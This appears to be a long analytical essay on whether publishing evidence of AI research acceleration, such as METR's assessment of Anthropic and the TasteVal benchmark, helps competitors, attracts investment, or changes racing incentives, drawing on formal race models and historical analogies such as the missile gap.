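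The secrecy also led a Soviet physicist to conclude that the Americans were working on a bomb. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, who was serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for work on fission and found almost nothing, not even a response to a discovery that he and a colleague had published in an American journal. He inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The Soviet government restarted its research later that year. Its spies had already reported on British bomb research, so Flyorov's letter was at most one of several causes.

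The Germans lacked a precise value that mattered for building a reactor. Flyorov inferred only that a foreign programme existed, but this was useful because the Soviet leadership had not yet committed to building a bomb. AI developers have already committed to automating research, so they have less to gain from learning that a competitor's research is speeding up. They are also harder to mislead than the German programme, because they can compare many training methods on their own computers instead of depending on a single measurement.

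DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study is a closer parallel in AI. Its researchers trained over 400 language models to find the best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. They found that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text their developers had used. Other developers could use this result to train their own models without repeating the 400 training runs. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful models. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is much less useful in this way, because developers can't use it to train a model.

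Flyorov had to infer secret work from the absence of published fission research, but today's competitors can be told that something was withheld. Anthropic's agreement with METR gave METR the right to say whether the company had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Competitors therefore know that Anthropic has something it considers worth hiding, but not what it is. Most of them would have assumed that any leading developer had something to hide.

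### How a test becomes a training target

A published benchmark can help a competitor train its models even if nobody publishes the scores. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a supply of tasks and an automatic way to score them, which published benchmarks often include.

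Developers can also use a benchmark without training on its tasks. They can write thousands of similar tasks and train on those, or they can train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. Choosing a version by its score lets the benchmark influence development even though no model sees the answers. This is ordinary practice. RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from a course on model training, describes developers using benchmark scores to make every training decision, from the mix of data to the version they release.

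Researchers have already used a public coding benchmark as the target for a small self-improvement loop. In 2025, a team from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program and tests each new version. One of the tests was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software with automatic checks. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50%, although its underlying language model stayed the same. The improvements also helped when the researchers swapped in other language models, so they were not specific to the original model.

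Whether a published benchmark speeds up AI when developers train towards it depends on what their models learn. If the models learn only the particular tasks, their scores rise without making AI research any faster, and the benchmark stops being informative. If they learn the underlying skill, the benchmark is still a fair measure, and publishing it has helped speed up AI. People who object to publishing a test sometimes cite both dangers at once, but the more of a rise in scores comes from memorised answers, the less of it reflects a real gain in skill.

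Evaluators who keep their tasks private mostly worry that models will have memorised the answers. Chan and colleagues point out that some tests of AI research ability come from public sources such as the code-hosting site GitHub, and that the solutions may have been in the models' training data. But outsiders can't check whether hidden tasks are any good. Evaluators could compromise by sharing the full set with governments and outside evaluators and publishing a small random sample, along with records of how models attempted it.

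The worry about teaching the underlying skill is greater for tests of research judgement. In 2026 Anthropic released TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model picks the proposal it thinks experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time, while the best model it tested agreed 60% of the time.

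One objection to TASTE is that Anthropic could use it as a target for improving research judgement in general, and so speed up all of its work. The counter-argument is that practice on one kind of hard-to-grade judgement seems to transfer poorly to others, since otherwise models would already be much better at them. This makes a single small benchmark less worrying, but with many such benchmarks, developers could look for training methods that improve performance on all of them, and those methods would be more likely to improve judgement in general.

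### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a second benchmark with a confusingly similar name, tests a model's judgement in choosing real experiments and interpreting their results. The model never writes code. It describes an experiment to a second AI agent, which runs it on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and reports back. The model then proposes another experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing or five days have passed. The second agent is the same in every run, so differences in coding skill do not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight research problems, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

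The main score is a "compute multiplier". If a model needs 10 hours of computing to match a result that took the human 20, its multiplier is 2. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Improving this skill could help a developer a lot. Doubling the multiplier has roughly the same effect as doubling the computing power available for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45), provided that AI chose all the experiments and the skill carried over to much larger ones.

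Jaffe and Sherburn withhold the eight tasks so that solutions do not end up in training data, but they publish their method in detail, including the full text of an unused example task. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, or about 240 hours in total. A human attempt cost about $9,100, so 24 attempts would cost roughly $220,000. A frontier developer could easily afford to build its own version, so keeping the tasks private probably does little to slow a competitor.

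Reinforcement learning on such tasks would be slow, because a single attempt can take days. Using them to choose between versions of a model would be much easier. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each of eight tasks. At Opus 5.5's average cost of $282 per attempt, those 48 attempts would cost about $13,500 per version.

The paper may also help developers in smaller ways, since a report meant to measure AI research can also contain advice on how to do it. Jaffe and Sherburn mention that frontier developers may not yet be training directly for this skill, which suggests a possible source of easy gains. Pointing this out is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. They also had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it used computing power about 1.4 times as efficiently, at 53% greater total cost. The evidence is weak, since the confidence interval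 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, and most developers would probably think of trying this anyway.

In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data for checking progress on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks this could be chance, but it suggests that a model gets about twice as much out of its computing power when it can check its progress. A published benchmark with automatic scoring gives that kind of feedback to anyone who wants to automate research on the same problem.

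TasteVal does not test everything that makes a good researcher, because its problems are fixed and a model never has to decide what is worth studying. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions, it found no component that was new to the literature. A developer that optimised for TasteVal might mainly get models that are quicker at tuning and combining known methods. That would still speed up research, but it might not lead to self-improvement that sustains itself.

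### What competitors know already

The main reply to these worries is that leading developers can make these measurements themselves, so publication mostly informs outsiders. The developers who most want to go faster are already short of chips, money and trained researchers, so more encouragement would do little to speed them up.

This reply is good when a publication reports only that research is speeding up, and fairly good when it also reports by how much. It is weaker when the publication describes methods, because a developer can't learn what a competitor has discovered from records of its own work. It is also weaker for developers some way behind the frontier, which can't yet run the most informative experiments. Wasil and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that the release of GPT-3 in 2020 probably helped others build similar models, through publicity, technical insights and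 open-source tools. But others could learn far more from the release of a model than from a productivity figure.

A second reply is that developers often find the same techniques independently. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people discovered that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. People at OpenAI had discussed the idea even before GPT-3 was trained, so withholding it would have achieved little. Yet the technique did not spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to the model and partly because it did not yet work very well. People can know about an idea for some time before anyone shows that it is worth using, and a measurement can show this. Keeping an idea secret is therefore less useful when others are likely to discover it, but a developer may still gain time by concealing how well it works.

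Wasil and colleagues add that disclosure is hard to reverse, whereas a developer that withholds something can publish it later. This favours caution when the effects are unclear, though a delayed warning about fast-moving research may be of little use. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because ignorance can be dangerous too. He also notes that secrecy has often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when a company says its data are too dangerous to share.

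The easiest policy to defend is to publish whether AI research has sped up and by how much, but withhold the methods behind the speed-up. Whether to publish breakdowns by type of work is a harder decision, because they can help a competitor decide where to use its agents, but outsiders need them to check whether AI caused the speed-up.

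## Whether published trends move money and researchers, and towards what

Published measurements can attract investors even if developers keep their methods secret. Investors have no use for a training recipe, but a curve of rising capability may help them decide where to put their money. If publishing the curve brings more money into AI, progress could speed up without competitors learning anything technical.

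The argument is that investors who see a steep trend raise their forecasts of AI companies' earnings and put in more money, while high pay and excitement draw researchers into the field. Developers then buy more chips, hire more people and make faster progress. The trend looks even steeper at the next measurement, and investors put in more money again.

### Where the argument can fail

AI companies' revenue may already give investors better evidence than a capability curve. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review from spring 2026, prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest measure to game. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026, and estimates that the company sells its AI for more than twice what it costs to run. Figures like these give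 investors a reason to buy in without seeing a benchmark.

New money may also buy fewer chips than it seems to. Wiblin reported in July that renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than it had in December. The number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20% a year. When supply is this tight, part of any extra spending raises prices. If a developer's budget and the price of chips both rise by 50%, the developer can buy no more chips than before.

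The world's supply of AI computing power was still tripling every year, though, and high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. But new factories and power connections take years. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, said on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that much of the investment in computing for the next few years is already "baked in". A chart published today would therefore mostly affect what companies build towards the end of the decade. Until then, a developer with more money can outbid others for chips, which speeds up that developer and slows down those it outbids.

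Experienced researchers are scarce too. Higher pay can move them between companies within weeks, but training new ones takes years. Extra labour also achieves little without extra computing power. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive by the spring, and calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

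Suppose a striking chart leaves a developer with 5% more research computing and 2% more research labour than it would otherwise have had. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, the developer's software progress would be about 3.3% faster (1.05^0.45 × 1.02^0.55). A capability that depended only on software and was due in 24 months would arrive a little over three weeks early. The inputs are invented, but a chart would have to change a developer's resources by far more than a few percent to have a much larger effect.

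The link from computing power to progress is better supported. Becker said on the podcast Odd Lots that AI companies' spending on research computing had grown at essentially the same exponential rate as METR's time horizons. This could be partly because progress attracts spending. On another podcast, Latent Space, Becker described a model in which halving the growth in computing power would also halve the growth in time horizons, with many caveats, including that some good ideas take little computing to find. If a published trend gave developers more computing power, it would probably speed up progress at least somewhat, but it is much less clear that publishing trends increases investment in computing power.

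### Investors and the time-horizon chart

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best place to look for an effect on investment, because it is better known on Wall Street than any other measurement of AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes investors studying the chart closely for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's scores, and repeats the half-joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

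One of Latent Space's hosts, who founded Kernel Labs, said in February 2026 that the chart was probably the most quoted one in the investment decks he sees. A host of Odd Lots said that people were basing many investment decisions on METR's charts. She gave one example, a Reddit discussion of Claude Opus 4.6's score in which a reader asked how to invest in OpenAI, although Anthropic makes Claude.

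This is good evidence that people use the chart to talk about investing, but weak evidence that it changes what they invest in. People who make investment decks are trying to raise money, and they choose charts that support a case they have already decided to make. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of how people read the chart, says it has probably influenced significant investment decisions, but its author admits to not having been in any boardrooms. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Odd Lots that METR gets few enquiries from investment firms. That is only weak evidence that the chart has little influence, since anyone can use it without contacting METR.

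The order of events is evidence against a large effect. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, in January 2025, two months before METR published the chart. The chart can't have started the boom, though it may have helped sustain it.

Some investors may also have been reacting to a misreading of METR's results. METR gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, which refers to how long the tasks would take a human, but one of the Odd Lots hosts assumed that the model could work alone for that long. Latent Space notes that misleading posts about one of METR's results got millions of views, while corrections from the people who made the chart got 69,000. METR therefore can't rely on caveats to limit the excitement.

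Painter nevertheless defends publishing. He asked himself whether, if automated AI research is coming, he would want Wall Street to think it isn't. He thinks humanity can't work out what to do about automated research unless everyone knows where it is heading, and he doesn't want to keep that information from one group just because its members might invest. This means accepting some extra investment to inform everyone else, which is reasonable if the extra amount is small compared with what would have been invested anyway.

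### "Situational Awareness" and its fund

In one case, money can be traced from a capability trend to a particular investor. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He used scaling curves, which relate a model's capability to the computing power and data used to train it, to argue that AI would soon match and then surpass humans. At about the same time, he launched a hedge fund with the same name. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that the fund's early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and that by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

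The reputation of Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund reportedly influenced at least one other investor. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, AI shares fell sharply, and Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares. According to an adviser to the fund, a large technology fund kept its own shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

Goldman reports that many AI safety researchers felt betrayed by the essay because it turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Others agreed with most of its predictions and were glad someone had publicised them. An AI governance expert said Aschenbrenner had mainly repackaged what people at the leading companies already believed. If so, the fund shows how much money a persuasive account of known trends can attract, but it is much weaker evidence of what a new measurement would do.

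Not all the money reached AI developers, either. The fund bet mainly on listed companies, and a fund that buys listed shares usually pays another investor, not the company. A higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later, but that is a weaker effect than paying for a data centre. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes large bets on electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners. These may matter more than another stake in a chip maker, because power is scarce and miners already have sites with large grid connections.

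The fund's collapse in 2026 is at least as informative as its growth. According to The Decoder, the fund peaked at $45 billion in assets with eight employees, and Aschenbrenner reported a return of 439% for the first half of the year. Calcalist, citing Reuters, reports that the fund's public share portfolio of roughly $16 billion lost 67% of its value in July. The fund had borrowed to increase its bets. If an investor puts in $100 and borrows $200, a 20% fall in prices wipes out $60, or 60% of the investor's own money. Lenders then demand more collateral, and the investor may have to sell while prices are down. The fund sold much of its portfolio to Citadel, a larger hedge fund.

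By the figures in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), $100 in the fund at the start of the year would have become about $539 by the end of June and $188.50 by the end of September. METR found no slowdown in Anthropic's progress over this period, so a flattening trend doesn't explain why the money left. Aschenbrenner's forecast didn't soften either, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still backed Anthropic. An investor can be right about the trend and still be forced to sell, so the flow of money into AI depends on credit as well as on beliefs about capability.

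### The fall in share prices on November 5

On the day METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. But Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in that week's midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

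It isn't even clear which way METR's report should have moved prices. According to the investment argument, news of faster progress should raise the price of AI shares, but the report could also have lowered it by making investors fear regulation. A single day's fall doesn't show whether the report lowered prices, raised them by less than something else lowered them, or had no effect.

A local television station posted AP's story on the assessment at 3:15 p.m. New York time, 45 minutes before the stock market closed. METR's own post may have gone up earlier, but unless the findings leaked, they can't have caused any part of the fall that came before they were published.

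An event study would be a better test. Economists use this method to estimate how much a share moved beyond what the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual drift. If a chip maker's shares have a β of 1.5 and no drift, they should fall 6% when the market falls 4%. If they fall 7%, the abnormal return is −1%. Such shares often move 2% for reasons unrelated to the market, so a 1% abnormal return on a single day can't be attributed to a publication. Averaging over 25 separate publications reduces the typical error to 0.4% (2% divided by √25), so an effect of 1% would be noticeable.

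The researchers would have to choose the publications before looking at prices, or they would tend to pick days when prices moved a lot. They would need a market index with few AI companies in it, because subtracting the movement of an AI-heavy index would remove part of the effect. They would also need to know what investors expected, since a score that everyone had predicted shouldn't move prices. And they would have to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the model's release. If METR scores a model three weeks after its release, a price change in the hour after the score appears is more likely to be due to the score.

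Even a clear effect on share prices would not show that anyone built a data centre because of a chart. An experiment could get closer to investment decisions by giving two groups of professional investors the same pitch, one with the time-horizon chart and one without, and asking how much they would invest. Their answers would be hypothetical, but the chart would be the only difference between the pitches.

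### Money and people for safety

The same trends could also bring money to safety research such as METR's. METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project, which collects large donations for ambitious charities.

METR is short of people more than money, according to its staff. On Odd Lots in April 2026, Becker said that staff at a retreat had come up with 20 or 30 research problems that seemed important to the world and that nobody else was likely to work on. METR, which then had about 30 people, could tackle one or two of them that quarter, or perhaps three. Painter said METR had been turning down chances to do new kinds of research with AI companies because it was short of staff. It tries to match the companies' cash salaries, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares.

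Other funders have put sizeable sums into safety. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That July the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. These funders had worried about AI for years, so it is hard to know whether published trends affected the amounts.

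The two programmes together total less than $80 million. Wiblin puts the AI industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion, which is more than 7,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the programmes are only part of safety funding, and much of the industry's spending goes on serving customers. But even if safety research received $1 billion a year from all sources, that would be one six-hundredth of the industry's capital spending.

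This imbalance can be used to argue for publication. Suppose publishing a measurement brings an extra $100 million to safety research and an extra $1 billion to AI companies' capital spending. The companies' spending would rise by less than 0.2%, while the two safety programmes could more than double. Publication could therefore make a bigger difference to safety than to capabilities, even if capabilities received ten times as much of the money. However, the extra safety funding would only help if there were people who could use it, and METR's experience suggests that they are hard to find.

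Some people have moved the other way. Aschenbrenner went from safety research at OpenAI to running a hedge fund, and hired Carl Shulman, a forecaster with deep ties to the AI safety field, as its director of research. Painter hopes the boom will eventually help METR recruit, as researchers who have made enough money at AI companies become willing to work for a nonprofit. A few have already joined. Becker pointed out that companies also have a commercial reason to fund some safety work, because a model that does what its users want is more useful. This gives them a reason to fund only part of the research that safety needs.

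### Anthropic's share sale and the suspicion of advertising

Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement in June 2026, days after filing to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* mentioned the timing and pointed out that nobody had audited the essay's figures. Several of its readers thought the warning was an advertisement.

It is reasonable to suspect that warnings about AI are a sales pitch, since a claim that Claude is speeding up its own development alarms people worried about losing control of AI but attracts people deciding whether to buy shares in Anthropic. One of the Odd Lots hosts didn't dismiss this explanation, but gave a reason to doubt that it is the only one: OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual corporate structures that limited their own freedom, which would be odd if the danger were only a sales pitch. Painter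 added that people in the San Francisco area were worrying about advanced AI more than a decade ago, before anyone had a product to sell, though he thinks some of those now at AI companies have mixed motives.

Anthropic's August risk report led readers to expect a smaller speed-up than the company privately estimated, and in November the company removed much of METR's strongest evidence. A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have done the opposite. But Anthropic may have reasons to play down its progress, such as avoiding stricter safeguards or keeping information from competitors. The pressure to exaggerate depends on who will read the figure and what they might do about it.

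Some of these figures have since appeared in documents with legal consequences. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. Investors can sue over false statements in such filings, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an essay. But it can still choose a true figure that sounds more impressive than it is, and the share of code that AI writes is easy to misread in this way.

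Sincere warnings can also attract money, which can come with obligations. Painter's main worry about investment is that companies will borrow heavily to build data centres, find evidence that their systems are dangerous, and then have to keep going to pay their debts. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic is counting on much higher revenue, and it may be able to renegotiate some of the contracts. Where it can't, slowing down would leave it with the same bills and less income to pay them.

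## How rivals respond when they learn where others stand

Reading about a rival's progress may make a developer more or less careful, even if it learns no new technique and receives no extra money. It can spend longer on testing if it finds that it is well ahead, but may drop tests to stay in front if the rival is close. Researchers have modeled this choice formally and reached different conclusions about whether competitors are safer knowing where they stand.

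### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

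Only the winner builds an AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

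Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its project would then succeed with a probability of just under s − d. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). So it undercuts the leader whenever

s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore holds its safety level at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is more than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the leading team.

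With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader tried a level of 0.5, the follower could win the race with a level of 0.19, and it would prefer a 19% chance of success to the certainty of getting nothing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 with the same lead, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. The follower never builds anything in this example, but the leader is less careful because the follower might.

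When each team knows only its own capability, it can't adjust to the size of the gap. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a level of caution equal to x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. More capable teams are more careful because they are more likely to be ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know even their own capability. These teams all choose the same safety level, s. If one of two such teams lowers its level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the chance of disaster if it wins also rises by ε, and it wins half the time. The gain and the added risk balance when s is µ/(2e), capped at 1.

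The table gives the chance of disaster in a two-team race for a few values of enmity and µ, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Upper limit of capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The paper's summary says that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, teams that already know their own capability become safer by learning their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception when they discuss their results.

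AI developers now measure their own models constantly, so they can't be completely ignorant of their own capability. The useful comparison is between developers who know only their own position and developers who know everyone's. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably argue that developers didn't know even their own capability, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI was to build.

When µ and enmity are both 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.1, it can raise its safety level to 0.7. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.7, it lowers its safety level to 0.1. So publication makes a clear leader more careful and a narrow leader less careful, and its average effect depends on how often competitors are close in capability.

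The risk also depends on the number of teams. When all capabilities are public and µ and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A measurement that leads new developers to enter could therefore add to the danger even if it led existing developers to take fewer risks.

### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to allow for this. They have two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score:

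chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model, in which the leader is certain to win.

When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives little advantage, so both states remain fairly careful. As the race becomes more decisive, a small gain in speed helps more, and the risk generally rises.

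When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. Secrecy is also dangerous, mostly because a state that knows it is weak assumes its rival is probably stronger and gambles by taking fewer precautions. With enough luck, it sometimes wins. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when the parameter m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. At an m of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

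Secrecy may help only a little in a decisive race. With the same enmity and capabilities but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States already had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. He did so after the launch, and the first American satellite followed about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the competition.

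These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them to illustrate it, so they do not test it. The last case also has other explanations. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty got access to civilian nuclear technology, and those that tried to build a bomb risked retaliation. Countries might therefore have stayed out of the nuclear arms race even if they had thought they could catch up.

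A hostile competitor may not become calmer when it learns that it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states deciding whether to use a risky technology, the weaker state holds back until it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable. So the same published lead could reassure one pair of competitors and make another more reckless.

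### How well the models fit AI

Both race models give each competitor a fixed capability, but AI may speed up its own development. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and each doubles its pace once its AI can do much of the research. The leader spends six months at the faster pace before the follower reaches it. By then the leader is ahead by twelve months of progress at the old pace, although the follower is still six calendar months behind.

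In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, doubling the lead lets the leader double its safety level, from 0.3 to 0.6 in the earlier example. A follower that learns from a report that the leader has sped up might then stop trying to win by cutting corners. But both developers would have had a strong reason to hurry before the doubling. Neither model captures this, because each team chooses only once.

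A measurement might also change how decisive people think the race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, reached 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive as uncertainty about the technology fell.

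Evidence of AI R&D acceleration could also make developers less careful, even if they learn nothing about who is winning. If METR's assessment convinces them that automated research reliably turns a small lead into a large one, they have more to gain from being slightly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded excitement about rapid progress could raise the risk needlessly, so overstating the acceleration would also do harm.

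The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also fits AI poorly, because several companies already run powerful models and any of them could have a serious accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well, it went up. Each competitor still bore all the lost speed from its own caution but got only part of the benefit, and the loser was usually the less careful of the two.

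In other respects, the models look too pessimistic about AI. They assume that every precaution slows development, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. They also leave out agreements between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. Competitors that can't see each other's progress would find it hard to agree on a joint pause and verify it.

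Publication in 2026 also differs from the modeled cases, in which either everyone's capability is public or nobody's is. METR has studied one developer, Anthropic, closely. A rival that reads the result learns roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, while Anthropic learns nothing about the rival. Suppose Anthropic leads by 0.1 but believes it leads by 0.4. With an enmity of 1, it would choose a safety level of 0.4, and a rival that knew the true gap could win by choosing 0.29. One-sided disclosure might therefore be worse than complete secrecy or complete openness, particularly for the company that discloses.

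*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which competitors racing towards artificial general intelligence deploy it early however large the shared catastrophe might be. If a country expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, it would lose any chance of winning by holding back and would still suffer the disaster. In a race like this, a measurement that made the danger look worse would not change their decisions. Evidence that the rival was holding back might still help, but it is much harder to produce.

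### Visible chips and hidden software

Forethought points out that an AI company can observe roughly how much computing power a rival has. As long as progress depends on buying more chips, companies can be reassured that a rival with few chips is not racing ahead, and that everyone has to wait for new chips to come out or for investors to pay for them.

Rapid progress in software would remove both kinds of reassurance. Suppose that each year, better algorithms halve the computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given quality. If AI triples the pace of improvement, the requirement halves three times in a year, to one eighth. The developer can then do as much with its chips as a company at the old pace could do with four times as many, but its data centres look no different from the outside.

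A competitor that doesn't know how fast its rivals are progressing has to guess. If it guesses too low, it may fall permanently behind, so it has a reason to plan for the worst. Forethought fears that developers will come to believe they must "rush or fall behind". This is a good argument for publishing the pace of progress, at least when it is slower than rivals fear, but publishing a faster pace would confirm their fears.

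The figure would also need to be fairly precise. If the estimate of software progress were as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the computing power needed for a given result could be falling by a factor of 2.5 to 8 each year. A nervous competitor who saw that range could still plan for a factor of 8.

Forethought also proposes that a responsible third party should have to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. If rivals could see that this overseer existed and had real power, they would have less reason to fear that the developer was secretly speeding up, and the developer would not have to reveal its methods or exact pace. This might reassure rivals more than a published growth rate would, because they would learn about the developer's intentions as well as its speed.

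### The missile gap

Between about 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs at the end of 1960, although according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA had estimated in late 1957 that it would have 100 that year, and the Air Force had estimated 500.

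Later estimates were still far too high. In early 1960 the intelligence agencies' joint estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (published by the State Department), predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs ready on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence expected 640 by the later date.

Some of the error came from confusing what the Soviet Union could build with what it would build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress figures for theoretical Soviet capability, which people then compared with actual American plans. Interests also played a part, since the Air Force and John F. Kennedy, who was campaigning for president against the party in power, both had more to gain from a large Soviet threat than from a small one.

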